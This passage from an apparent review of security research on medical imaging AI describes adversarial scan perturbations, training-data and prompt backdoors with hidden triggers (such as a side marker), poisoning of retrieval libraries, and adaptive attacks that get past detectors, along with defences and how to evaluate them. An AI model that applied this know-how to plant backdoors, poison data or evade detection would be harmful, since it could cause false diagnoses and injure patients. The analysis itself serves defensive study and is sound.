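The attacker must also be able to alter the prompt. Someone who can replace a file in the PACS may be unable to change the instructions that a product sends to its model, and would need another way to alter the prompt, such as through the patient's history if the product includes it. An attack that works on the scan alone would be a greater concern for most hospitals.

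### Changes outside the diseased area

In their main tests, Ghosh and colleagues used an attack called MedFocusLeak, which targets VLMs through the image alone. It leaves the diseased area untouched and changes only the background, which can include healthy tissue. A language model first writes a false but plausible diagnosis for the image. The attack then adjusts the background until several public image encoders represent the scan somewhat as they would a picture of that text. It also shifts the encoders' attention away from the disease and towards the altered background.

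This attack adds no visible words to the scan, unlike attacks that write a false diagnosis on the image. It works only if changes that mislead the public encoders also mislead the target model.

The researchers tested 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT, MRI, mammograms, ultrasound and skin photographs, on six VLMs. GPT-4 compared each model's descriptions of the original and altered images and scored how much the diagnosis had changed. It gave a low score if the second description named a different type of scan, because a chest X-ray report that discusses an MRI would not fool anyone.

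| Average divergence score | Best rival attack, all images | MedFocusLeak, all images | MedFocusLeak, CT | MedFocusLeak, chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| QwenVL-7B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

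A score of 0.48 could mean that about half of the descriptions changed completely or that all of them changed somewhat, so it should not be read as a 48% success rate. The score also compares two descriptions by the same model, so it can rise when the first one was wrong and the second one is right. The main results include no score for two descriptions of the same unaltered image, which would show how much the wording varies without an attack.

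The attack transferred to the commercial models, though less strongly than to the open ones. It did only modestly better than earlier attacks. The paper says that on GPT-5 the attack's combined score for misdirection and image quality was nearly double that of the next-best attack, but the scores in its results are 0.40 and 0.33.

The claim that the changes are imperceptible is also doubtful. The perturbation budget was 16/255, or about 6% of the intensity range, and earlier research found that changes of 1% were visible on X-rays compared side by side. Three medical interns rated how well the altered images preserved the originals, giving an average of 3.5 on a scale where 3 means noticeable but still interpretable and 5 means indistinguishable. Halving the budget to 8/255 made the attack less effective, lowering its score from 0.48 to 0.34 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.74 to 0.57 on QwenVL.

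The interns also rated how much harm the false text could do, giving it an average of 3.94 on a scale where 3 is mildly misleading and 5 is likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. In one example, a model described a brain MRI as showing a mass in the left temporal lobe, possibly a metastasis. After the attack, it gave a fluent and consistent description of a normal brain with no masses or lesions and with aligned midline structures.

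Standard defences, such as adding noise to the image, weakened the attack but did not stop it. Its score fell to about 0.51 on QwenVL and to 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, which was less than half the undefended score for that model. Ghosh and colleagues emphasize that the attack still did better than a rival attack. Cropping or blanking the area outside the body might also remove some of the perturbation, but not the part on healthy tissue.

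These results come from general-purpose and medical VLMs that wrote one-paragraph descriptions of single images. A radiology report covers a whole examination, often with hundreds of slices and earlier scans for comparison. A perturbation that misleads a model about one slice might have little effect when the model also sees the neighboring slices.

### The GPT-4.1 test

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested a different attack on GPT-4.1, using 100 chest X-rays divided evenly between four labels: normal, Covid-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. They altered the X-rays using a public image encoder, without querying GPT-4.1. The attack success rate was 61%.

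GPT-4.1 had to choose one of the four labels, state its confidence and add a brief description, which is closer to classification than to writing a report. In one example, it labelled an unaltered X-ray "lung opacity" and the altered version Covid-19, both with high confidence. It described hazy patches near the edges of both lungs in the altered version, a typical Covid-19 pattern. Because the model had already chosen the label when it wrote the description, a convincing description is weak evidence that it found those signs in the image.

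The 61% is hard to interpret without GPT-4.1's accuracy on the unaltered X-rays. The researchers counted a misdiagnosis as a successful attack. If that includes X-rays the model would have got wrong anyway, the attack caused fewer than 61 errors. Random guessing among four labels would be wrong 75% of the time. The labels also overlap, since Covid-19 pneumonia itself causes lung opacities, and the researchers acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. Getting the model to call a diseased X-ray "normal" would be a clearer and more dangerous failure, but the 61% does not separate such cases from confusion between lung diseases.

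The stated budget of 8/255 also understates how much some pixels could change. The attack gives every pixel a small allowance and distributes the rest according to how relevant each pixel is to a caption of the image. If m is a pixel's relevance divided by the average relevance, its limit in grey levels is

1.6 + 6.4m.

A pixel of average relevance can change by 8 levels, but one with three times the average relevance can change by 20.8. The 8/255 budget is therefore an average, whereas most other studies set a maximum.

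The two transfer attacks target different parts of the image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that earlier attacks made many of their changes to background that the target model might ignore, so they concentrated on the areas that a caption describes. MedFocusLeak changes only the background. The attacks probably differ because their aims do. An attack that destroys the evidence for a correct answer has to change the pixels that contain it, while an attack that adds a false signal can put it elsewhere if the model attends to it.

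Newer models are not clearly safer. A stronger version of Zhang, Bai and colleagues' attack changed GPT-4o's captions of everyday photographs in 80.0% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 81.7%, according to an AI judge. The researchers did not repeat the X-ray test on GPT-5.4.

### When the text barely depends on the finding

A generated report can mention a nodule even when the model has barely used the part of the image that shows it. Radiology reports repeat the same phrases, and some findings usually occur together, so a model can often predict the next sentence from the previous one or from the patient's general appearance. The probability of the next token in the formula above then depends heavily on the earlier text and only weakly on the relevant part of the image.

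In *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial nodules into 55 chest CT scans and asked seven vision-language models whether a nodule was present. As a control, they made "sham" edits that added matching noise in the same place but no nodule. Four of the models responded no more to nodules than to shams, even when the nodules were 30 mm across. The nodules were still present after preprocessing, so these models received the evidence but did not use it.

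One of the four models, CT-CHAT, had seemed able to detect real nodules. The researchers erased the nodules from real scans and compared how well each model separated the patients whose nodules had been erased from patients without nodules. The table shows the AUROC on two public datasets.

| Model | CT-RATE, before and after erasing nodules | LIDC-IDRI, before and after erasing nodules |
|---|---|---|
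| CT-CHAT | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| NV-Reason-CT | 0.93, 0.82 | 0.88, 0.60 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.76, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.59, 0.51 |

Erasing the nodules made no difference to CT-CHAT, so it must have been using something else in the scans, perhaps other signs of disease. NV-Reason-CT clearly used the nodules, but it still reached 0.82 on CT-RATE without them. It may also have relied on other signs, or the researchers may not have erased every nodule.

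A model can also respond to a nodule too weakly for the response to be useful. MedGemma 1.5 gave a higher nodule score to 94% of scans after the researchers inserted a 20 mm nodule, but its AUROC was only 0.72. If an inserted nodule raises every patient's score by μ, and scores already vary between patients with a standard deviation of σ, then

AUROC ≈ Φ( μ / (σ√2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. MedGemma's scores rose by 0.81σ on average, which gives Φ(0.57), or 0.72. The differences between patients largely drowned out the nodule.

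This weakness could help an attacker. If the nodule has little influence on whether the model writes "a" or "no", a small perturbation may be enough to reverse the choice. If the rest of the image has a lot of influence, the attacker can change that instead of the nodule. Both are plausible, but neither Koser and colleagues nor the attack studies tested whether models with weaker links to the image are easier to manipulate. The weakness can also hinder an attack. CT-GAN's false tumours might have no effect on CT-CHAT, because it overlooks real ones too.

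### Answers that survive an erased lesion

Current commercial models have a related problem. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from 219 images, including colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT, and filled the gaps with artificial tissue. Nine commercial vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered a yes-or-no question about each image.

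The models were right about 82.9% to 88.8% of images that contained a lesion. They also reported a finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of images edited to remove the lesion, compared with 9.0% to 30.9% of unedited images without lesions. None of the models reported a finding on a blank grey image, so the question alone did not cause them to report one.

To check that the models were not simply reacting to editing, the researchers made a control edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion in place. They then calculated an evidence sensitivity gap:

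ESG = Pr(finding denied | lesion erased) − Pr(finding denied | control edit)

Here "denied" means the model answered "absent" or referred the case to a person. A model whose answers depended entirely on the lesion would score 1, and one that gave the same answer every time would score 0. The commercial models scored between 0.269 and 0.470.

Some of the answers counted as false were probably right. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist viewed 36 of the erased images and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 images they accepted as clear, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). The sample is small, and more radiologists are still reading the images, but the result suggests that imperfect erasing does not explain the whole effect. Some questions were only about whether there was "an abnormality", so "yes" could be correct if the image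 showed a different one. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 37.7% to 53.5% of the erased images.

This is a reliability failure rather than an attack, because nobody was trying to mislead the models. An adversarial attack changes the answer while leaving the evidence for the diagnosis intact. Here the researchers removed that evidence, and the answer often stayed the same. Someone who erased a tumour to obtain a normal report would fail in many of these cases, but this does not protect patients, because the same model may report disease that is not there.

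The researchers trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control-edited images, which improved its results on edited images. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was right about 84.9% of images with lesions. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model it was built from. On new datasets it also missed more real lesions than the three commercial models used for comparison. In one test it labelled a collapsed lung "absent" in all 48 X-rays that showed one. Its first stage of training had included only four such X-rays. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did better on the colonoscopy pairs.

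These were all answers to yes-or-no questions. The problem could be worse in a full report, where a model has more earlier text to rely on, but the study's only open-ended test used 36 cases.

### How to score an attack on a report

Researchers often score generated reports by how many words or short phrases they share with a reference report. BLEU, a common measure, combines the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four. Suppose a 150-word report says "there is a nodule" and an attack changes "a" to "no". One word no longer matches, and neither do the two pairs, three triples and four runs of four that contain it. The score is

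(149/150 × 147/149 × 145/148 × 143/147)^¼ ≈ 0.98.

The attacked report gets an almost perfect BLEU score although it reverses the diagnosis. A harmless rewording could score much lower. Someone who used BLEU to measure this attack would conclude that it had nearly failed.

A model can also get high overlap scores without being useful. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) describe "template collapse", in which a model gets such scores with repetitive, generic text that leaves out clinical terms. An attack meant to hide nodules would appear to succeed every time on a model that never mentions them.

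*CT-FineBench* (2026) tests report-scoring methods on reports that reverse details such as a finding's position, size or severity while keeping the wording as similar as possible. A good method should give these reports low scores. But the test reports never add or remove a finding, so they don't show whether a method would catch the omissions and fabrications in Irshad and colleagues' attack.

A better score would count findings and report omissions separately from fabrications. For omissions, it would include only findings that are really present and that the model reported before the attack:

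omission rate = findings reported before the attack and lost after it / findings reported before the attack

Suppose 100 scans show a nodule, and a model reports it in 70 of them without an attack and in 30 under attack, all from the original 70. The omission rate is 40/70, or 57%. Counting every missed nodule would give 70%, but that includes 30 nodules the model missed even without the attack. The fabrication rate is calculated the same way, using scans without a nodule that the model described correctly before the attack.

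Some lost findings are also more misleading than others. The statement "no nodule" is false, whereas a report that doesn't mention nodules may look incomplete and prompt the radiologist to check. A blinded radiologist should judge whether the error would change the patient's care and whether the rest of the report contradicts it. Rerunning the model on the unaltered scan, and on the same scan with random noise of the same size as the perturbation, would show how many findings disappear without an attack.

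## Poisoned training data and reference libraries

Attackers who cannot reach a patient's scan can affect the report by corrupting the examples a model learns from, or the library of past cases it consults when it writes. Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters, so deleting the data does not undo the damage. It often plants a backdoor that stays dormant until its trigger appears. A false case in the library does not change the model, so deleting the case stops the harm. It needs no trigger and can affect any patient whose scan resembles it.

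### A side marker as the trigger

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, planted a backdoor in a VLM that was triggered by a common mark on chest X-rays, the "L" that labels the left side. They trained the model on 2,000 chest X-rays so that it described each image normally but also recommended an invented medicine when the marker was present. In a test on 50 X-rays, the model recommended the medicine for 98% of images with the marker and 2% of images without it. It never did so before the training.

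Two percent of 50 is one image, so the true rate of accidental activation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. Even at 2%, a department that used the model on 200 X-rays a day would see about four unexplained recommendations daily, which would be hard to hide.

An "L" on an X-ray would not arouse suspicion, but many genuine X-rays have one, so a backdoor triggered by any "L" would activate constantly and soon be discovered. An attacker would need a marker with a particular style or position. The study does not report how the model responded to other hospitals' markers.

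Yuan and colleagues built a second kind of backdoor that swaps one word and changes little else. On everyday photographs, it made a model label a dog as a cat in 98% of images with the trigger. They did not test it on X-rays, where "left" in place of "right" would be much easier for a radiologist to miss than a sentence recommending a strange drug.

The attacker in these experiments is the model's developer, who controls all of training. An outsider who can only slip images into a dataset has less power. The researchers also tested BadNets, an older method that works through poisoned data alone, by poisoning a tenth of the training photographs. It succeeded 42% of the time at swapping a word and 56% at adding a sentence, compared with 98% and 100% for *BadToken*.

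### A backdoor in a small add-on

A hospital may also pay a supplier to adapt a large medical model. In prompt learning, the supplier leaves the model unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers, called a prompt, that the model receives together with the name of each diagnosis. This needs few images and little computing power. *BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest supplier could hide a backdoor in the prompt.

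Their trigger combined a small patch in the corner of the image with faint noise across the rest, at most 8 grey levels out of 255. They trained each prompt on 32 images per diagnosis. They report poisoning 5% of the images, but their example of 8 images out of 288 is 2.8%. The table shows their results on three collections of chest X-rays.

| Model and X-ray collection | Accuracy, honest prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Images with trigger given the attacker's label |
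|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-X | 82.2% | 80.5% | 99.4% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 96.5% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-X | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% | 62.0% | 99.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% |

Only MedCLIP on MIMIC-CXR lost much accuracy on ordinary images. A hospital could have recognized that loss only by comparing the prompt with an honestly trained one. Otherwise, it would have seen 47% accuracy and might have blamed the small training set.

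Adding a patch to a patient's scan is simpler than adding calculated noise to every pixel. On microscope images, the patch alone worked 83% of the time. Hanif and colleagues did not report how often it worked alone on X-rays.

### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

Training on poisoned data asks the model to do two jobs at once:

min over θ of Σ_clean L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f(B(x); θ), t)

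Here B(x) is an image with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants. A large network can usually learn both tasks well, because the trigger is easy to recognize and ordinary images do not contain it. A test on ordinary images measures only the first sum, so the second could have any value.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, found that testing a model on ordinary images can fail to reveal a backdoor. The data were 4,708 public chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels and labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". Tamang added a small white square to some of the pneumonia images and relabelled them "normal". With 1% of the training set poisoned (about 47 images), the models classified 98.9% of pneumonia images as normal when the square was present. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models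 trained on clean data.

At 10% poisoning, average accuracy fell to 75.6%. Most of the drop came from one of the five training runs, which scored lower than a model that always answered "pneumonia". Tamang could not say whether the poisoning caused that run's low score.

Checking labels by hand is no sure remedy at the 1% level. If a radiologist reviews 100 training images at random, the chance that none of them is poisoned is about

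0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If a reviewer finds a poisoned image, it will look like a mislabelled pneumonia, and medical datasets contain many honest mistakes. To recognise the attack, the reviewer would have to find several of these images and notice that they all had the same white square.

### Looking for poisoned images inside the model

Poisoned images often stand out in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an image and giving an answer. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The model's response to the trigger has to be strong enough to override everything else in the image, and the model may learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the disease. In Tamang's data, the model would label both a poisoned pneumonia image and a healthy X-ray "normal", but their activations would differ.

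Tamang's detector combines two methods from 2018 that use this difference. The spectral signatures method takes all the images with the same label, subtracts their average activation ā from each image's activation a, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each image then gets a score:

s = ((a − ā) · v)²

A high score means that the image is far from the average in that direction. Activation clustering sorts the images into two groups by the similarity of their activations and flags the smaller group if it is no more than 35% of the class. This limit matters because the method always produces two groups, even when every image is clean. The detector converts each image's spectral score to a rank from 0 to 1 within the class and averages that rank with the image's flag, which is 0 or 1.

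| Images | Training set poisoned | Spectral signatures (AUROC) | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

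The combined detector and clustering alone were both nearly perfect on the X-rays, and clustering flagged none of the clean ones. Tamang does not claim that the combination beats clustering. On clean photographs, clustering wrongly flagged about 3% of the images in two of five runs.

Both methods failed on the photographs at 10% poisoning, although the backdoor itself worked 97.2% of the time. The share of a class that is poisoned depends on the size of the class. If the attacker poisons a fraction p of the whole training set, and the target class originally made up a fraction q, the poisoned share of that class is

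c = p / (q + p).

Each of the ten classes of photographs makes up 10% of the set, so c = 0.10 / 0.20 = 50%. That is above the 35% limit, and clustering flagged nothing. Normal X-rays make up 25.8% of their set, so c is 28%, which is below the limit.

Tamang considers this a plausible explanation for clustering's failure but does not explain why spectral signatures failed. The scoring formula may be the reason. If clean and poisoned images form two groups a distance D apart, the class average lies cD from the clean group and (1 − c)D from the poisoned one. When half the images in the class are poisoned (c = 50%), these distances are equal, so both groups get the same score.

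The tests used a single trigger, a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom-right corner, which spanned more than a tenth of the width of these tiny images. A side marker or faint noise on a full-size X-ray would be harder to detect. The simulated attacker also knew nothing about the detector. Qi and colleagues had already shown, on standard image benchmarks, that an attacker who knows about spectral signatures and activation clustering can design poisoned data that evade both. Hanif and colleagues observed that images with their trigger did not form a single cluster, unlike those in earlier attacks, but they did not run a detector.

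*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a wider review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found similar gaps. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. In the review's own experiments, spectral signatures often preserved the model's accuracy but left the backdoor working.

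Tamang's detector also needs the training images and access to the model's internals. A developer who buys images from outside could use it to screen them before releasing a product, but a hospital that buys a finished model usually has neither the images nor that access. In *BadToken* and *BAPLe* the supplier is the attacker, so only the attacker could run the check.

### A few false cases in the library

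Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked RAG systems that search by image and give a vision-language model the report stored with the closest match. In their method, M3Att, the attacker can add a few cases to the library and has a sample of similar cases, but does not know which patients will have scans.

Chest X-rays show the same anatomy from a few standard positions, so the search software's encodings of them form a limited number of dense groups. A case near the middle of a group is close to the scans of many future patients. Genuine cases are crowded there too, so M3Att slightly alters each false case's image to move its encoding closer to the middle. Yang and colleagues added 40 false cases, less than 1% of the library. In one test on IU-XRay, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports,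 a false case ranked first for 32.6% of queries and in the top five for 75.9%.

The false report must then influence the VLM. Models trained on a lot of medical text often ignore or correct blatant errors, such as a diagnosis that doesn't fit the image at all. But radiologists can reasonably disagree about whether a heart is slightly enlarged, or which of two similar-looking conditions explains a shadow. M3Att's reports stay within that range of disagreement, so the model is less likely to ignore or correct them. The attack needs both the altered images and the false reports. When the researchers left out either one, the models' performance recovered.

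The table shows the share of reports generated for IU-XRay that were factually consistent with the originals. The middle columns use the same search model, SigLIP. The last column includes only queries for which the search retrieved a false case, so comparisons with it are approximate.

| Model | No library | Clean library | Poisoned library | False case retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.1% | 74.4% | 55.6% |
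| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 84.8% | 81.7% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 85.7% | 79.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | 76.2% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 20.0% | 84.8% | 68.4% | 2.8% |

For the four general-purpose models, the poisoned library lowered the share by only 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Most patients never receive a false case, but those who do fare much worse than the average suggests. A hospital that monitored only the average could easily attribute a 3-point fall to chance. On MIMIC-CXR, a larger collection, the share fell by 2 to 6 points, from starting values between 20% and 55%.

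Every model wrote more consistent reports with the poisoned library than with no library, so switching it off would not have been a good response. Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med did worse with the poisoned library than with no library only for patients who received a false case.

These scores don't show how many errors would have changed a patient's care. A report counted as consistent only if all its facts matched the original, so calling a normal heart slightly enlarged counted as much as missing a collapsed lung. Language models judged the reports, although their scores agreed fairly well with those of two medical PhD students (correlation 0.85). All five tested models are also more than a year old.

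### Altering the scan to change the search

An attacker can also misdirect the search without altering the library. *Medusa* alters the new patient's X-ray so that the search software matches it with reports of the wrong disease. The researchers started with 100 chest X-rays that the system had classified as normal and tried to make it report pneumonia. Its library held 1,000 genuine pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal ones. The researchers calculated the image changes on substitute models, without access to the system's internals.

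The attack's success depended heavily on the search model. With changes of up to 8/255, LLaVA-Med wrote a pneumonia report for 98% of the X-rays when the system searched with PMC-CLIP, 66% with BiomedCLIP and 63% with MONET. At 2/255, the figures were 98%, 48% and 14%. Two older attacks did almost as well against PMC-CLIP even at 2/255, so that search model may be easy to disturb.

The researchers report an average success rate of over 90%, but their detailed results reach that level only for pneumonia reports by LLaVA-Med with changes of up to 32/255, about an eighth of the intensity range. Changes that large would probably be visible on an X-ray. Four methods of cleaning the image before the search left success rates between 39% and 57%, but the researchers did not design the attack to get past them.

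*Medusa* requires access to a particular patient's scan, and each altered scan affects only that patient, whereas M3Att requires permission to add to the library, and its 40 cases can affect patients the attacker knows nothing about. Checking the library does not help against *Medusa*, because every report in it is genuine. A digital signature on the patient's scan would expose *Medusa*'s changes, but not the false cases that M3Att adds to the library.

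### Records and reviews

A provenance record shows where an image or report came from, who added it and when, and includes a fingerprint that reveals later changes. With such records, a hospital could limit its library to cases from its own archive that a radiologist has signed. If one entry proved false, the hospital could find everything else from the same source. Developers could do the same with training data. But these records don't show whether an entry is correct, so a false case added by a trusted employee would still have a valid record.

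Records would help more against M3Att if the library also checked the scanner's signature on each image, though few scanners sign their images. The check would detect altered pixels, which the attack partly depends on. An attacker could still pair a genuine, typical X-ray with a false report, but Yang and colleagues found that the attack was weaker without the alterations.

Yang and colleagues tested seven automatic filters, which looked for unusual images or text, mismatches between the two, and suspiciously high or low similarity to the patient's scan. Even the best one only reduced the share of queries for which a false case ranked first from 32.6% to 25.2%. Most such filters look for entries that stand out, but M3Att makes its entries as typical as possible.

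Human reviewers also struggled. Two medical PhD candidates looked for false reports among 200. When two of the 200 were false, their average F1 score was 0.087. F1 combines the share of false reports that were flagged with the share of flagged reports that were false. A reviewer who flagged 21 reports and caught one of the two false ones would get that score. With 20 false reports, the average rose to 0.486. The reviewers were not described as radiologists and were asked to judge the text, so a radiologist who could compare each report with its image might do better.

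A hospital could review fewer entries by focusing on those the system retrieves most often. In the test described above, 40 false cases came first for 32.6% of queries, or about 0.8% each. They made up less than 1% of the library, so it held more than 4,000 cases. An average case would therefore come first for less than 0.025% of queries, and the false cases did so more than 30 times as often. Some genuine cases are also retrieved often, but reviewing them would still be worthwhile because an accidental error in one would reach many patients. Yang and colleagues did not test this approach, and an attacker could respond by spreading the attack over more entries.

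### The cost of repair

A poisoned reference library is the easiest to repair, because deleting the false cases is enough to protect future patients. Earlier patients' reports may still have relied on those cases. If the system logs which cases it retrieved for each report, the hospital can recheck only the affected patients. Otherwise, it might have to recheck every patient whose report was produced after the false cases were added.

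A poisoned prompt is also fairly easy to replace, since training a new one takes few images, but the hospital would need a supplier it trusts. A backdoor in the model itself is much harder to fix. The developer has to find and remove the poisoned data, retrain the model and repeat its clinical testing. A hospital that bought the model can rarely do any of this and may have to stop using the model in the meantime.

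Fine-tuning the existing model on clean images is an alternative that requires fewer resources. Yuan and colleagues tried it on their two kinds of backdoor, using everyday photographs.

| Clean images used for fine-tuning | Added sentence still appears | Swapped word still appears | Swapped word appears without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| 500 | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 96% | 15% |
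| 2,000 | 0% | 87% | 30% |

Fine-tuning quickly removed the added sentence but hardly affected the swapped word. The researchers suggest that swapping two meaningful words, such as "dog" and "cat", makes the backdoor more stable by tying it to features the model has already learned. Fine-tuning also weakened the link between the swap and its trigger, so the wrong word began to appear in descriptions of images without the trigger. In a hospital, this would put more patients at risk but also make the backdoor easier to notice.

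## Defences tested against attackers who know them

An attacker may study a defence and design an attack to get past it, so a defence that stops existing attacks may still fail. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested five defences published at well-regarded conferences against both kinds of attack. One defence kept a lung nodule classifier 80.4% accurate under the type of attack its designers had tested it against. When the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, accuracy fell to zero.

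### Five defences for medical images

MGM learns what activations clean images typically produce in the last hidden layer, and flags images that fall far outside that range. GMM does this separately for each diagnosis and adds adversarial training. The ensemble averages the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. The denoiser builds a noise-removing network into the classifier. RBF adds layers whose output depends on how close an input is to learned reference points, which is intended to reduce the effect of small changes.

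Levy and colleagues tested each defence against the original attack and then against an informed one. For the informed attack, they generally included the defence, or a simplified version of it, in the calculation that chose the pixel changes. They kept the changes within the limits that the defence's designers had used. The first six rows of the table show accuracy. The last two show Dice scores, which measure how well the model's outline of a lesion overlaps the correct one, as percentages.

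| Defence and images | No attack | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Informed attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-rays | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble, lung nodules on CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser, chest X-rays | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF, chest X-rays | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM, chest X-rays | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM, retinal scans | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
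| RBF, brain MRI | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF, skin images | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

Under the informed attack, MGM's AUROC for separating altered images from clean ones was 0, meaning it rated every altered image as more normal than every clean one. Clean images scatter around the average, but the attack had moved the altered images very close to it. A defender could flag images that are unusually close to the average, but an attacker who knew this could keep the altered images slightly further from it.

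RBF and GMM held up better than the other defences, but 22.9% accuracy on a yes-or-no task is still worse than guessing. On chest X-rays, the RBF layers lowered accuracy even under the original attack, from 62.3% for the undefended model to 50% for the defended one.

The denoiser's designers claimed only that it protects against attackers who lack access to the model. Levy and colleagues stayed within that limit by building their attack on substitute models with the same defence, yet accuracy still fell to 3%. They tested "the most effective" altered images but did not explain whether they chose the most effective version of each X-ray or dropped the X-rays on which the attack did badly. Dropping X-rays would exaggerate the attack's success.

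The researchers also tested modified versions of two defences, the ensemble and the RBF network. The original networks performed poorly on the researchers' unaltered images, so they used standard ResNets instead. They also could not obtain the RBF designers' code. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the published versions of these two defences.

Levy and colleagues conclude that all state-of-the-art defences for medical imaging "do not provide any security". They tested only five defences, which is too few to support a claim about all of them, but their results show that a defence's score against the original attack doesn't reliably predict how it will perform against an attacker who knows about it. They advise hospitals to secure their networks and use digital signatures instead.

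### Why a near-perfect detector can fail

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* concluded that simple software can easily detect adversarial examples in medical images. The study attacked ResNet-50 classifiers with four standard methods: FGSM, BIM (a repeated version of FGSM), PGD and Carlini-Wagner. On chest X-rays, a detector that used activations from the network's late layers reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 against each attack.

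They also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the other three, with an AUROC of 1.00 every time. That result probably overstates the detectors' performance, because the training and test sets contained the same images, altered by different attacks, and the detectors had already been trained on every clean image in the test. The main results don't have this problem because they used separate images.

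Both papers can be right because their attackers had different aims. Standard attacks are designed only to make the classifier wrong, and they tend to push its score further than necessary. Suppose a network gives healthy scans a disease score of about −2 and diseased scans about +2, and diagnoses disease above 0. Real scans almost never score outside the range −5 to +5. A standard attack keeps raising the score until it reaches its limit on how much it may alter the image, and might take a healthy scan from −2 to +12. A detector that flags scores outside the normal range would catch it. An attacker who knows about the detector can aim for +2 instead, which the detector would not flag because it is a typical score for a diseased scan.

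Medical classifiers probably make this easier, because very small changes can fool them. In the same study, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner each cut accuracy on chest X-rays from 94% to 0% with changes of 1/255. An attacker allowed larger changes can use the remaining allowance to fool the detector.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. One of the study's detectors measures how closely an image's output scores match those of training images with the same label. It scored 1.00 against all four standard attacks on retinal photographs. *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) tested the same method, also on retinal photographs, against attacks that imitate the activations of clean images. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58, about the same as guessing. The two studies used different photographs and settings, so the attack may not account for the whole drop.

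The paper that reported the hopeful result attributed its detectors' success to standard attacks disturbing large parts of the image outside the diseased areas. It had already suggested that attacks concentrated on diseased areas might fool the detector as well as the classifier.

### The standard for adaptive testing

This kind of retest comes from outside medicine. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from the main machine learning conferences. The designers had already tested nearly all of these defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

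The usual mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it for the new one. Other designers gave the attack too few steps to finish, or combined conflicting goals in one formula. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the ones they replaced. The researchers conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences.

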